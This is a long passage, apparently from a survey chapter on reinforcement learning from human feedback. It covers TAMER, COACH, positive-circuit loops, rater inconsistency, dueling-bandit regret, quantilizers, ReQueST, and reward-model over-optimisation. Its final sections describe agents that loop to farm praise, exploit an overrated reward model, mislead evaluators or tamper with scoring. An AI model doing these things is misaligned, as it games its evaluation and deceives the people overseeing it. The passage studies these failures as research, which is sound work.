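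TAMER's premise that human feedback already accounts for long-term consequences is weakest on open-ended missions. Nobody knows what lies beyond an unexplored narrow cave passage, so praise for entering it is a guess. Praise for advising someone to leave a comfortable job is a forecast about the next ten years. If the forecast is wrong, the low scores that follow apply to later actions, and TAMER doesn't pass them back to the original advice. A far-sighted agent would pass them back, but such agents have trouble learning from praise.

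### Going round in circles for praise

People praise more than they punish. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it scores between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of a person's scores were positive. Most people gave mainly positive scores even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some said they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Others may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

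In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents. Of these, 45 had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. The 45 included the eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Encouragement does no harm to an agent that looks only at the next score. Now suppose that a far-sighted agent is 19 steps from its goal, with a discount of 0.99. The trainer gives it +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking straight there earns

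$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{18} \approx 17.4$$

and then the task is over. Stepping forward and back for ever earns

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

so the agent never arrives. An extra 20 points for reaching the goal would only raise the first total to about 34. The trainer could prevent the shuffling without a bonus, but she would have to take off at least 0.97 for every step back, which is almost as much as she gives for a step forward. Few people punish that consistently.

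Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. To see how common it was, they used a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out. They had new agents maximise the rewards from models fitted to each of 19 trainers' scores, under various discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. These agents collected more predicted reward than agents that reached the top.

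The 19 trainers had been scoring short-sighted agents, and might have scored far-sighted ones differently. So in another experiment, 42 people each trained a robot live to find water in a small maze, with a discount of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The higher the discount, the fewer robots learned the task. Some trainers adapted. With discounts of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer with a discount of 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop that earned net praise.

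Knox and Stone fixed the problem in the maze by moving the robot back to the start when it reached the water and letting it count the praise it would receive on the next round. Reaching the water then no longer meant an end to praise. With 107 new trainers, robots did about equally well at every discount below 1. Many of the far-sighted robots had also learned where the water was, while the short-sighted ones had learned only a route to it. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 robots successfully trained with a discount of 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at a discount of 0.9 and none at lower discounts.

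The remedy depended on a maze so small that the robot could recalculate the value of every square 40 times between steps. In a large environment, an agent mostly updates the values of places near it. When Knox and Stone limited the maze robots to similar updates, the robots did much worse. They had received praise on squares near the start, while distant squares still had their initial value of 0, so they probably stayed where they had been praised. Knox and Stone concluded that practical systems of the time should stay short-sighted.

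An open-ended mission such as exploration has no end point, so the original problem of an agent looping to avoid finishing matters less. A preference for familiar places is a much more serious problem, because an agent that gets generous positive feedback while exploring a cave may learn to stay near the entrance.

### Praise for improvement

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people score the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. The researchers told each worker that their dog was already good, alright or bad at this, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. Bad dogs walked across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took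 the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

The trainers scored each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round was identical for everyone, but the average scores were not:

| Earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's scores are close to a quantity called the advantage:

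$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the return it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from the start. The advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is therefore how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in that state.

If the learner whose three actions average 4, 6 and 9 has always taken the first action and now tries the second, the advantage is $6-4=2$, so it gets praise. If it has always taken the third, the second action has an advantage of $6-9=-3$, so it gets criticism. Once it takes the third action every time, that action's advantage is $9-9=0$, which fits earlier observations that trainers praise a good habit less and less.

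The dog experiment is good evidence that scores depend on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence for the advantage formula. A dog that takes the same detour three times has an advantage of zero in the third round, yet trainers gave it a score of −18.3. They may have been annoyed that two rounds of feedback had made no difference.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around the advantage. It has no reward model, and each score $f$ changes the policy directly:

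$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change those numbers to make action $a$ more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and criticism moves it the other way. Many standard algorithms make the same kind of update using an advantage estimated from rewards. If the trainer's scores equal the true advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. But the trainer can't see the policy and has to infer it from watching the agent.

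In a test on a small wheeled robot with a camera, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the other two, which built on earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, so the test was more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

A robot experiment exposed a flaw in TAMER. The researchers trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using a rapid burst of praise, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They praised it once for this, and it moved forward. The earlier burst had led TAMER to predict a large score for staying still, so a single point lowered that prediction below the one for moving. Under COACH, any praise makes an action more likely.

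Shifting standards matter more when the mission is open-ended. A Tetris trainer can count the lines cleared, but someone training an agent to explore may have only earlier expeditions for comparison. If the agent usually maps one kilometre a day in spring and four in autumn, a two-kilometre day may earn praise in spring and criticism in autumn. A reward model fitted to both scores would average them and rate a two-kilometre day as neither good nor bad.

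COACH avoids the contradiction by applying each score only to the policy the trainer was watching. Old scores therefore soon become useless, whereas a reward model can keep learning from them. The designer also can't use advantages to judge how well the mission is going, because a good explorer and a bad one both get zero once their behaviour stops changing.

### Late scores and silence

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. The wheeled robot chose an action 30 times a second, so it took 6 to 24 further actions before a score arrived. TAMER divides each score among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one, while COACH applies it to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. The right delay depends on the task. MacGlashan and colleagues set it to 0.2 seconds, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019),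 which used a neural-network version of COACH, found that just over a second worked in Minecraft.

People can also score an action before the learner takes it. Sophie's trainers could click on an object to show what their score was about, and 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpret this as a hint to pick the object up, since an empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement to praise. The learning algorithm instead applied the praise to whatever Sophie had just done.

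A trainer who presses no key may be satisfied, disappointed or out of the room. TAMER ignores silence for this reason. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, show that this wastes information. They classified 227 training sessions by when the trainer usually responded:

| Trainer usually responds to | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 125 |
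| Both correct and incorrect actions | 93 |
| Incorrect actions only | 6 |
| Neither | 3 |

With the most common kind of trainer, silence usually means that the agent got it wrong. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the trainer misjudges an action, $\mu_+$ the chance that she stays silent after an action she considers correct, and $\mu_-$ the same for one she considers incorrect. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu_+ + \epsilon\mu_-$$

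$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \epsilon\mu_+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu_-$$

For a trainer with $\mu_+ = 0.1$, $\mu_- = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the probability of silence is 14% after a correct action and 86% after a mistake, so silence is about six times as likely after a mistake. For a trainer who only punishes, the two probabilities are reversed.

The agent doesn't need to know in advance which kind of trainer it has. One of Loftin and colleagues' algorithms, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits while it learns the task. In studies with real users, the team's algorithms needed less feedback than algorithms that treated scores as numbers to maximise.

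A trainer's silence is easier to interpret in simple tasks where every action is either right or wrong. When a trainer says nothing about an agent's choice of passage in an unmapped cave, she may have no opinion. Silence is even harder to interpret in a well-being app that asks for a weekly rating, because a user may skip a week that was uneventful or one that was too miserable to think about.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

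People often disagree with each other's feedback, and often with their own a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers from a chatbot that could draw on its memory of them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

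Suppose a person has a fixed preference and answers the same question twice, with each answer independently matching that preference with probability $p$. The two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If $p = 0.8$, one answer in five is a mistake and the two answers agree 68% of the time. Two people with the same preference would also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between raters can be explained without any difference in values.

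Raters may also disagree because some of them changed their minds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference, although a rater's judgments may also depend on how long she has been working, what she has just read and when she last had a break. As with a bias shared by AI graders, collecting more judgments won't correct a shift that affects everyone at the end of a long day. Most datasets record only the request, the two responses and the choice, so nobody can check afterwards whether the rater's state affected her choice.

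*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of very similar requests. It reports systematic inconsistencies in individual people's scores. A small difference in wording can be a good reason for a different score, so this evidence is less direct than evidence from asking someone the same question twice.

A designer can check unreliable raters against the result on a fixed task, but there may be nothing to check them against on an open-ended mission. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by taste. A person who rates her weeks lower than she did a year ago may have become unhappier or come to expect more, and the ratings alone don't show which.

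Modelling each rater separately helps with some of this. I-SABL does so for trainers' use of silence. For comparisons, a designer can add a number $\beta_k$ to the Bradley–Terry model for how consistent rater $k$ is:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_k(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

A rater who answers at random gets a $\beta_k$ of 0 and has no influence on the learned rewards. But this model still assumes that all raters share the same rewards. If most raters are geologists, a conservationist who answers with perfect consistency will look unreliable, and the model will give her less influence. Giving her her own reward model would fix that but require many more answers from her.

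### Comparing recordings instead

In most current systems, people judge recordings or written answers when it suits them, rather than scoring the agent live, and the agent carries on in the meantime. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this essential to making the method practical. It also avoids several problems with live scoring, particularly if people compare clips.

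When evaluators compare clips, their reaction time no longer matters because each clip has a definite beginning and end. They can say that two clips are equally good or that they can't compare them, so the designer doesn't have to guess what a lack of feedback means. An encouraging evaluator can't prefer both clips, and one whose standards have risen will still prefer a two-kilometre day to a one-kilometre day.

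Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, and the designer's choice of that constant can bring back the loop problem. If most steps earn a positive reward, an agent that can delay finishing has an incentive to do so, even though no evaluator praised it too much.

Comparisons also don't correct for changes in what a person values. If she starts to care about the bats halfway through the project, her later choices will conflict with her earlier ones, and the Bradley–Terry model will treat the conflict as random error.

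Comparisons don't stop people from looking ahead either. Suppose an evaluator prefers a clip in which the agent walks towards a narrow, unexplored passage to one in which it stands still. She likes the first clip because of what may lie beyond the passage, but the reward model is trained as if she liked the steps themselves, so it assigns them a reward. Unless the reward model has also been trained on clips in which the agent backs away, a far-sighted agent may learn to collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the passage, backing away and approaching again, without ever going through.

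## Learning and measuring progress when the best behaviour is unknown

A designer who trains an agent on people's judgements also needs to know whether the agent is getting better. The textbook measure, regret, compares the agent's score with the best possible score. On an open-ended mission, nobody knows the best possible score, and there may not be one. Researchers have used other reference points instead: the option that wins the most comparisons, a change the agent could have made in the situations it met, or a level the designer considers good enough. None of these helps with behaviour the agent has never tried, so the designer also has to decide what to show the evaluator and when to stop looking.

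### Regret from comparisons

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list, and an evaluator says which one she prefers. The learner never sees a score. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the ways to define regret in this setting.

Let $q_{i,j}$ be the probability that the evaluator prefers option $i$ to option $j$. An option that wins more than half the time against every other option is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If there is one, and we mark it with a star, the usual regret after $T$ comparisons is

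$$R^T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\Delta_{*,i(t)} + \Delta_{*,j(t)}}{2}, \qquad \Delta_{*,j} = q_{*,j} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $i(t)$ and $j(t)$ are the two options in comparison $t$. Suppose evaluators prefer the north cave to the south cave 70% of the time, and to the east cave 80% of the time. Comparing the south cave with the east cave then costs $(0.2+0.3)/2 = 0.25$, and comparing the north cave with the south cave costs 0.1. Comparing the north cave with itself costs nothing, but it also teaches the learner nothing.

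A more lenient version, weak regret, counts only the shortfall of the better of the two options, so it is zero whenever the north cave is one of them. This suits an agent that offers someone two plans and carries out the one she picks. One algorithm keeps the winner of each comparison and matches it against a new challenger. If there is a Condorcet winner, the algorithm's expected total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

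### Preferences that run in a circle

There may be no Condorcet winner, because a group's preferences can run in a circle even if each member's are consistent (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015, *Contextual Dueling Bandits*). Suppose ten evaluators compare three policies for exploring a cave. The deep policy follows the longest passage, the wide policy maps every side passage, and the careful policy avoids the bats.

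| Evaluators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Deep | Wide | Careful |
| 2 | Wide | Careful | Deep |
| 4 | Careful | Deep | Wide |

The deep policy beats the wide one by 8 votes to 2, the wide one beats the careful one by 6 to 4, and the careful one beats the deep one by 6 to 4. Whichever policy the designer chooses as the reference for regret, another one beats it and so has negative regret. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent this cycle because it gives each policy a single number. If fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, the model would rank the deep policy first, even though six in ten evaluators prefer the careful one.

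One substitute is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. Here each policy beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners and regret against them is always zero. Another is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average share of the vote. Deep is the Borda winner with 60%, ahead of careful at 50% and wide at 40%. Dudík and colleagues object that duplicates can change both winners. If the designer adds a second policy identical to careful, wide now beats two policies and becomes the only Copeland winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. This matters because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

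Learning algorithms can also fail if they assume a Condorcet winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) describes one designed to show that every option except the winner loses to another option. When preferences form a circle, every option loses to another, so the algorithm may fail to find even a Copeland winner.

Dudík and colleagues' own solution is to let the agent choose at random. Let $P(a,b) = 2q_{a,b} - 1$, which is 1 if $a$ always wins and −1 if it always loses. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities $w(a)$ such that

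$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } b$$

A random choice with these probabilities therefore wins at least half the time against any option. John von Neumann's work on games guarantees that such probabilities exist. In the example, the agent should choose careful 60% of the time and wide and deep 20% each. Against deep, it then wins with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.5$, and its probability of winning against wide or careful is also 0.5.

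Regret becomes the margin by which the best single opponent would have beaten the agent's choices $a_t$ and $b_t$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[P(\pi,a_t) + P(\pi,b_t)\right]$$

An agent that always chose wide would have a regret of 60 after 100 rounds, because deep beats wide by 0.6. Always choosing deep would give a regret of 20.

Choosing at random seems reasonable for an agent that goes out every week, since over a year each group of evaluators gets some of what it wants. It makes less sense for advising someone on whether to leave her job, because she will do that only once. Because the opponents all come from the list, an agent can also have no regret while a much better policy remains undiscovered.

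### Regret in the situations the agent met

Dueling bandits also assume that the learner can compare the same options again and again under the same conditions. Bowling and Elelimy drop this assumption. They treat each moment of an agent's history as the start of a new world, and ask how well the agent did in the worlds it found itself in. The comparison is with a deviation, a rule that changes the agent's policy in a systematic way, such as "do the same, but turn back at noon". The regret for not having applied deviation $\phi$ is

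$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big( v_{\phi(\sigma)}(h_t) - v_{\sigma}(h_t) \Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the agent's learning rule, which picks a policy after each history $h_t$, and $\phi(\sigma)$ is the same rule with the change applied. The value $v_{\sigma}(h_t)$ is the agent's expected discounted return over the next $H$ steps, and $v_{\phi(\sigma)}(h_t)$ is what that expected return would have been with the change.

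Suppose that on four mornings the expected returns are 5, 4, 6 and 3 if the agent turns back at noon, and 6, 4, 3 and 3 if it doesn't. The differences are −1, 0, 3 and 0, so the regret, which is their average, is 0.5. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each one tends to zero as it gains experience. The set might contain every deviation of the form "always follow this one policy". The formula doesn't depend on an optimal policy, so it still makes sense when there isn't one. It does require a reward, and Bowling and Elelimy assume that the designer's preferences meet all five conditions for a Markov reward.

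They consider three objections. The most obvious is that nobody can know what would have happened with the change. They reply that the agent can estimate it if it sometimes acts as the deviation would. If the agent turns left at a fork one time in five and the deviation always turns left, the agent multiplies the results of its left turns by five and ignores the others. This gives the right answer on average, but the multipliers compound, so with ten such forks in a row, a run that happened to go left every time would count nearly ten million times. An agent that advises people would also have to give some of its advice at random.

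The second objection is that an agent that had turned back on Monday would have been somewhere else on Tuesday. Bowling and Elelimy accept this but deliberately leave it out of the formula, which measures how much the agent would prefer to have made the change in the situations it actually encountered. They note that some standard reinforcement-learning methods make a similar choice. The drawback is that the measure gradually stops reflecting early mistakes. If an agent blocks its only way out of an empty chamber on the first day, no later change of policy would earn it any reward, so its average regret falls towards zero.

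The third objection is that, for the same reason, deviation regret doesn't rank agents. The trapped agent may have less regret than one that is exploring very well but could do slightly better. Bowling and Elelimy call this objection fair. They think a partial ordering may be possible, and that researchers who want to rank agents may still have to use ordinary returns. The measure is best for judging whether an agent is adapting well to its circumstances. Behdin and colleagues recommend it for agents that keep learning after deployment, because the usual alternative, long-run average reward, makes little sense when an agent can permanently break something or lose a user.

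### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for looking for something good enough and then stopping. If the designer considers a score of $g$ good enough, she can replace regret with the shortfall

$$\max\big(0,\; g - R(x)\big)$$

which she can calculate without knowing the best score. With three actions that average 4, 6 and 9, and $g = 5$, the learner can stop as soon as it is confident about the second action. It gives up three points per try, and neither it nor the designer will ever find out.

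*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents designed around a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration set. In one example, an agent must buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. For mapping a cave, the set might be 3 to 5 kilometres of new passage with at most 10 disturbed bats. The agent works out which results are still possible from each situation and updates its target accordingly. If it maps 1 kilometre and disturbs 4 bats on the first day, it must then map another 2 to 4 kilometres and disturb at most 6 more bats.

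Many courses of action usually meet such a target, and the agent can choose among them by other standards, such as how cautious they are. An agent that maximises a score can do this only when several courses of action tie for the highest score. Aiming for a target requires a model of the environment that covers every situation the agent could reach, and nobody has one for an unexplored cave. The target also applies to averages, so it has the same weakness as the earlier limit of 10 disturbed bats on average.

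A quantilizer is another way to avoid maximising. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $P$ of actions, for instance the things people normally do. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$:

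$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact version that also handles ties at the threshold. Under this formula, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution. Suppose people would come up with 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest score is a disaster that the score fails to penalise. An agent that maximises the score will choose the disaster. With $q = 0.1$, a quantilizer picks one of the top 100 plans at random, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

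The protection weakens with repeated use. A quantilizer that makes a fresh choice every day for 100 days, with a 1% risk of disaster each time, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. This is a serious problem for exploration, because there is no record of what sensible people do in a place nobody has entered, and an agent that picks from what people already do won't invent a better way to explore. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure.

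### Liked but mediocre

A satisficing learner deliberately settles for less than the best behaviour, but an agent that is trying to maximise can also do so unintentionally, because its evaluators score only what it does.

Suppose an agent can explore a cave by the main passage, a side passage or a tight squeeze, and evaluators would score these 6, 4 and 9 on average. The evaluators have seen 25 trips through the main passage and a few through the side passage, but none through the squeeze. The reward model predicts a 3 for the squeeze because evaluators disliked some similar-looking clips of crawling, so the agent always takes the main passage.

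If individual ratings typically vary by about 2 points, the average for the main passage is accurate to about 0.4 points after 25 trips and to about 0.1 after 400. The designer sees steady scores of 6 and a reward model that predicts them more and more accurately. But the model still predicts 3 for the squeeze, and the agent still loses 3 points on every trip. Comparisons wouldn't reveal the loss either, since both clips in every pair now show the main passage.

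Occasional random choices solve this small problem. If the agent picks one of the three routes at random on a tenth of its trips, it has a 97% chance of trying the squeeze within 100 trips. But if a good result takes five unusual choices in a row, and the agent makes each with probability 1/30, it will succeed by chance about once in 24 million attempts. One response is to reward curiosity, and another is to choose more carefully what the evaluator sees.

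### Asking about things that haven't happened

If users can judge only what an agent has already done, the agent has to do something harmful before they can object to it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by showing the user imagined behaviour. Its method, ReQueST, trains a model of the environment from recordings, then uses the model to generate clips of things the agent might do. The user labels each step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels train several reward models. The agent starts acting in the actual environment only when the user is satisfied with what the reward models have learned.

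Ideally, the program would pick the clip whose labels would improve the agent most, but that is far too hard to calculate. It composes four kinds of clip instead:

- clips on which the reward models disagree most, because a label will settle something;
- clips with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can catch behaviour the models wrongly rate as good;
- clips with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger;
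- clips as different as possible from those the user has already labelled.

For each kind, the program looks for the clip $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how well the clip fits the purpose and $p(\tau)$ is how likely it is according to the model of the environment. A high $\lambda$ keeps clips realistic, while a low one allows stranger clips that may be more informative or may make no sense to the user.

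Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019). In one task, an agent had to reach a goal near one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in the test. Agents trained by earlier methods found the goal at once, stopped exploring and never learned that there was a trap. In the test, they ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

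The researchers designed this test to make earlier methods fail, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the methods compare on other tasks. In a fairer comparison, a rival method used the same model of the environment but composed clips at random. ReQueST still learned faster in the navigation task and did clearly better in a car-racing game. It was not fully safe, however, because the recordings used to train the model of the environment came from an agent moving at random, which could have fallen into the trap during recording.

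Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, mostly closed that loophole by having people make the recordings. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering around a simulated arena with apples to eat and, in one version, a cliff edge to avoid. They spent another ten hours giving feedback, drawing a curve over each imagined clip to show how good each moment was instead of labelling steps.

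Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent, which fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. But its agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. ReQueST also needed a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the contractors' curves rewarded being close to apples. Without the bonus, the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there.

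ReQueST could teach an agent exploring a cave to keep away from ledges and deep water if people have recorded enough of both elsewhere. It can't show the evaluator a kind of chamber that the model lacks the data to simulate. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise danger when they see it, and expect this assumption to become less safe as AI systems become more capable.

### Knowing when to stop

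Rahtz and colleagues found that more feedback stopped helping after about 250 curves. They could tell that this wasn't the best possible result, because the arena had three apples and another agent had eaten them all. On an open-ended mission, nobody knows the best possible result, so researchers can't check a plateau against it.

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent that still receives feedback should keep learning unless it can find an optimal policy. To allow for a range of acceptable performance, they say an agent may count as having stopped learning if it stays within some small distance $\epsilon$ of a single policy. In one experiment, an agent swings a pole upright while its hinge slowly rusts. As the rust builds up, copies that have stopped learning no longer push hard enough, while the agent that keeps learning copes. They also cite Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code.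 It gets a new version about every two hours, based on which suggestions programmers accept. This led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

This is a good argument against stopping merely because scores have levelled off. But Behdin and colleagues limit it to feedback that designers can trust, and scores may level off because the feedback has stopped being informative. Suppose an agent's weekly reports on a cave have scored 8 out of 10 for three months. The agent may have stopped improving, it may be improving in ways the evaluator can't see, or the evaluator may be raising her standards as fast as the reports improve.

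To check whether the evaluator's standards have risen, the designer can mix in reports from three months ago without saying which are which. If the evaluator now gives the old reports a 6, the agent has improved. If she can't tell old from new, the designer should test her by deleting a passage or moving a chamber in a good map and asking which version is better. An evaluator who misses these errors couldn't have noticed if the agent had learned to avoid them.

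Small improvements are hard to detect even with a good evaluator. It takes about 800 comparisons to show reliably that she prefers the new reports 55% of the time rather than 50%, and about 20,000 if she prefers them 51% of the time. The designer may do better to give the evaluator more time, a guide to the cave or a more experienced colleague than to collect more comparisons. If the differences then become obvious, the agent had not reached a plateau.

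ReQueST offers another check, because it looks for the clips that are hardest for its reward models to score. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the user can stop giving feedback when those clips are ambiguous to her too. At that point, more of her feedback probably won't help, though a better evaluator's might. If she finds the clips easy to judge, her feedback can still improve the models.

These tests work only for differences that the designer can create or that an available evaluator can recognise. A designer can leave a passage out of a map, but she can't create an improvement that nobody has thought of. If the agent keeps learning from an evaluator who can no longer tell whether its exploration is improving, it can still raise its scores by changing what the evaluator does notice, such as how well it writes its reports.

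## What happens when an agent optimises approval

An agent that learns from approval will do more of whatever raises its score. Exploring better is one way to raise it, but the agent may also find behaviour that the reward model overrates, mislead the evaluator, change what she likes, or interfere with the process that delivers her scores. Each of these failures reaches further into the world than the one before, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the next.

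### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model is most accurate about behaviour that resembles its training data. An agent that maximises the model's predictions moves away from that behaviour and towards behaviour the model overrates. Over-optimisation means raising the predicted score so far that people's actual approval falls.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They fitted smaller reward models to as many as 90,000 of its comparisons between chatbot answers. When they optimised a chatbot against the small models, those models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

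They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the chatbot's policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting policy $\pi_0$, using a quantity called the KL divergence:

$$K = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$. If the chatbot now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in a hundred, $K = \log 100 \approx 4.6$.

The simplest way to optimise is to have the chatbot write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward, which makes $K = \log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed the curve

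$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and a random answer scores 0. Keeping the best of 10 answers then gives a gold score of 0.83, the best of 148 gives 1, and the best of 10,000 gives 0.81. By about 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues worked out the curve from values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

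Part of the gap between the two scores is ordinary noise. If a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, half of any apparent improvement is noise. But the true score still rises, so such noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the chatbot will learn to ramble.

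Designers commonly reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with $K$. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although other settings might have given different results. Collecting fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes looks more promising. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. With $\beta = 0.25$, four rounds over a distance of 4 would add about 1.4.

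These were GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a designer should optimise if she has $M$ comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

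$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the true reward varies between answers, and $p$ is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given request. If $\sigma$ and $p$ are both 1, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9, and a million limit it to 5.4. Once $K$ is well above $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can add little and may do harm.

Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the best gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ fitted about as well. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, and that the designer chooses every pair in advance. On an open-ended mission she has good reason to keep choosing new pairs, so the formula is a better guide to one round of training than to a whole mission.

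### When a proxy can be gamed

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one, whether somebody wrote it by hand or a program learned it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

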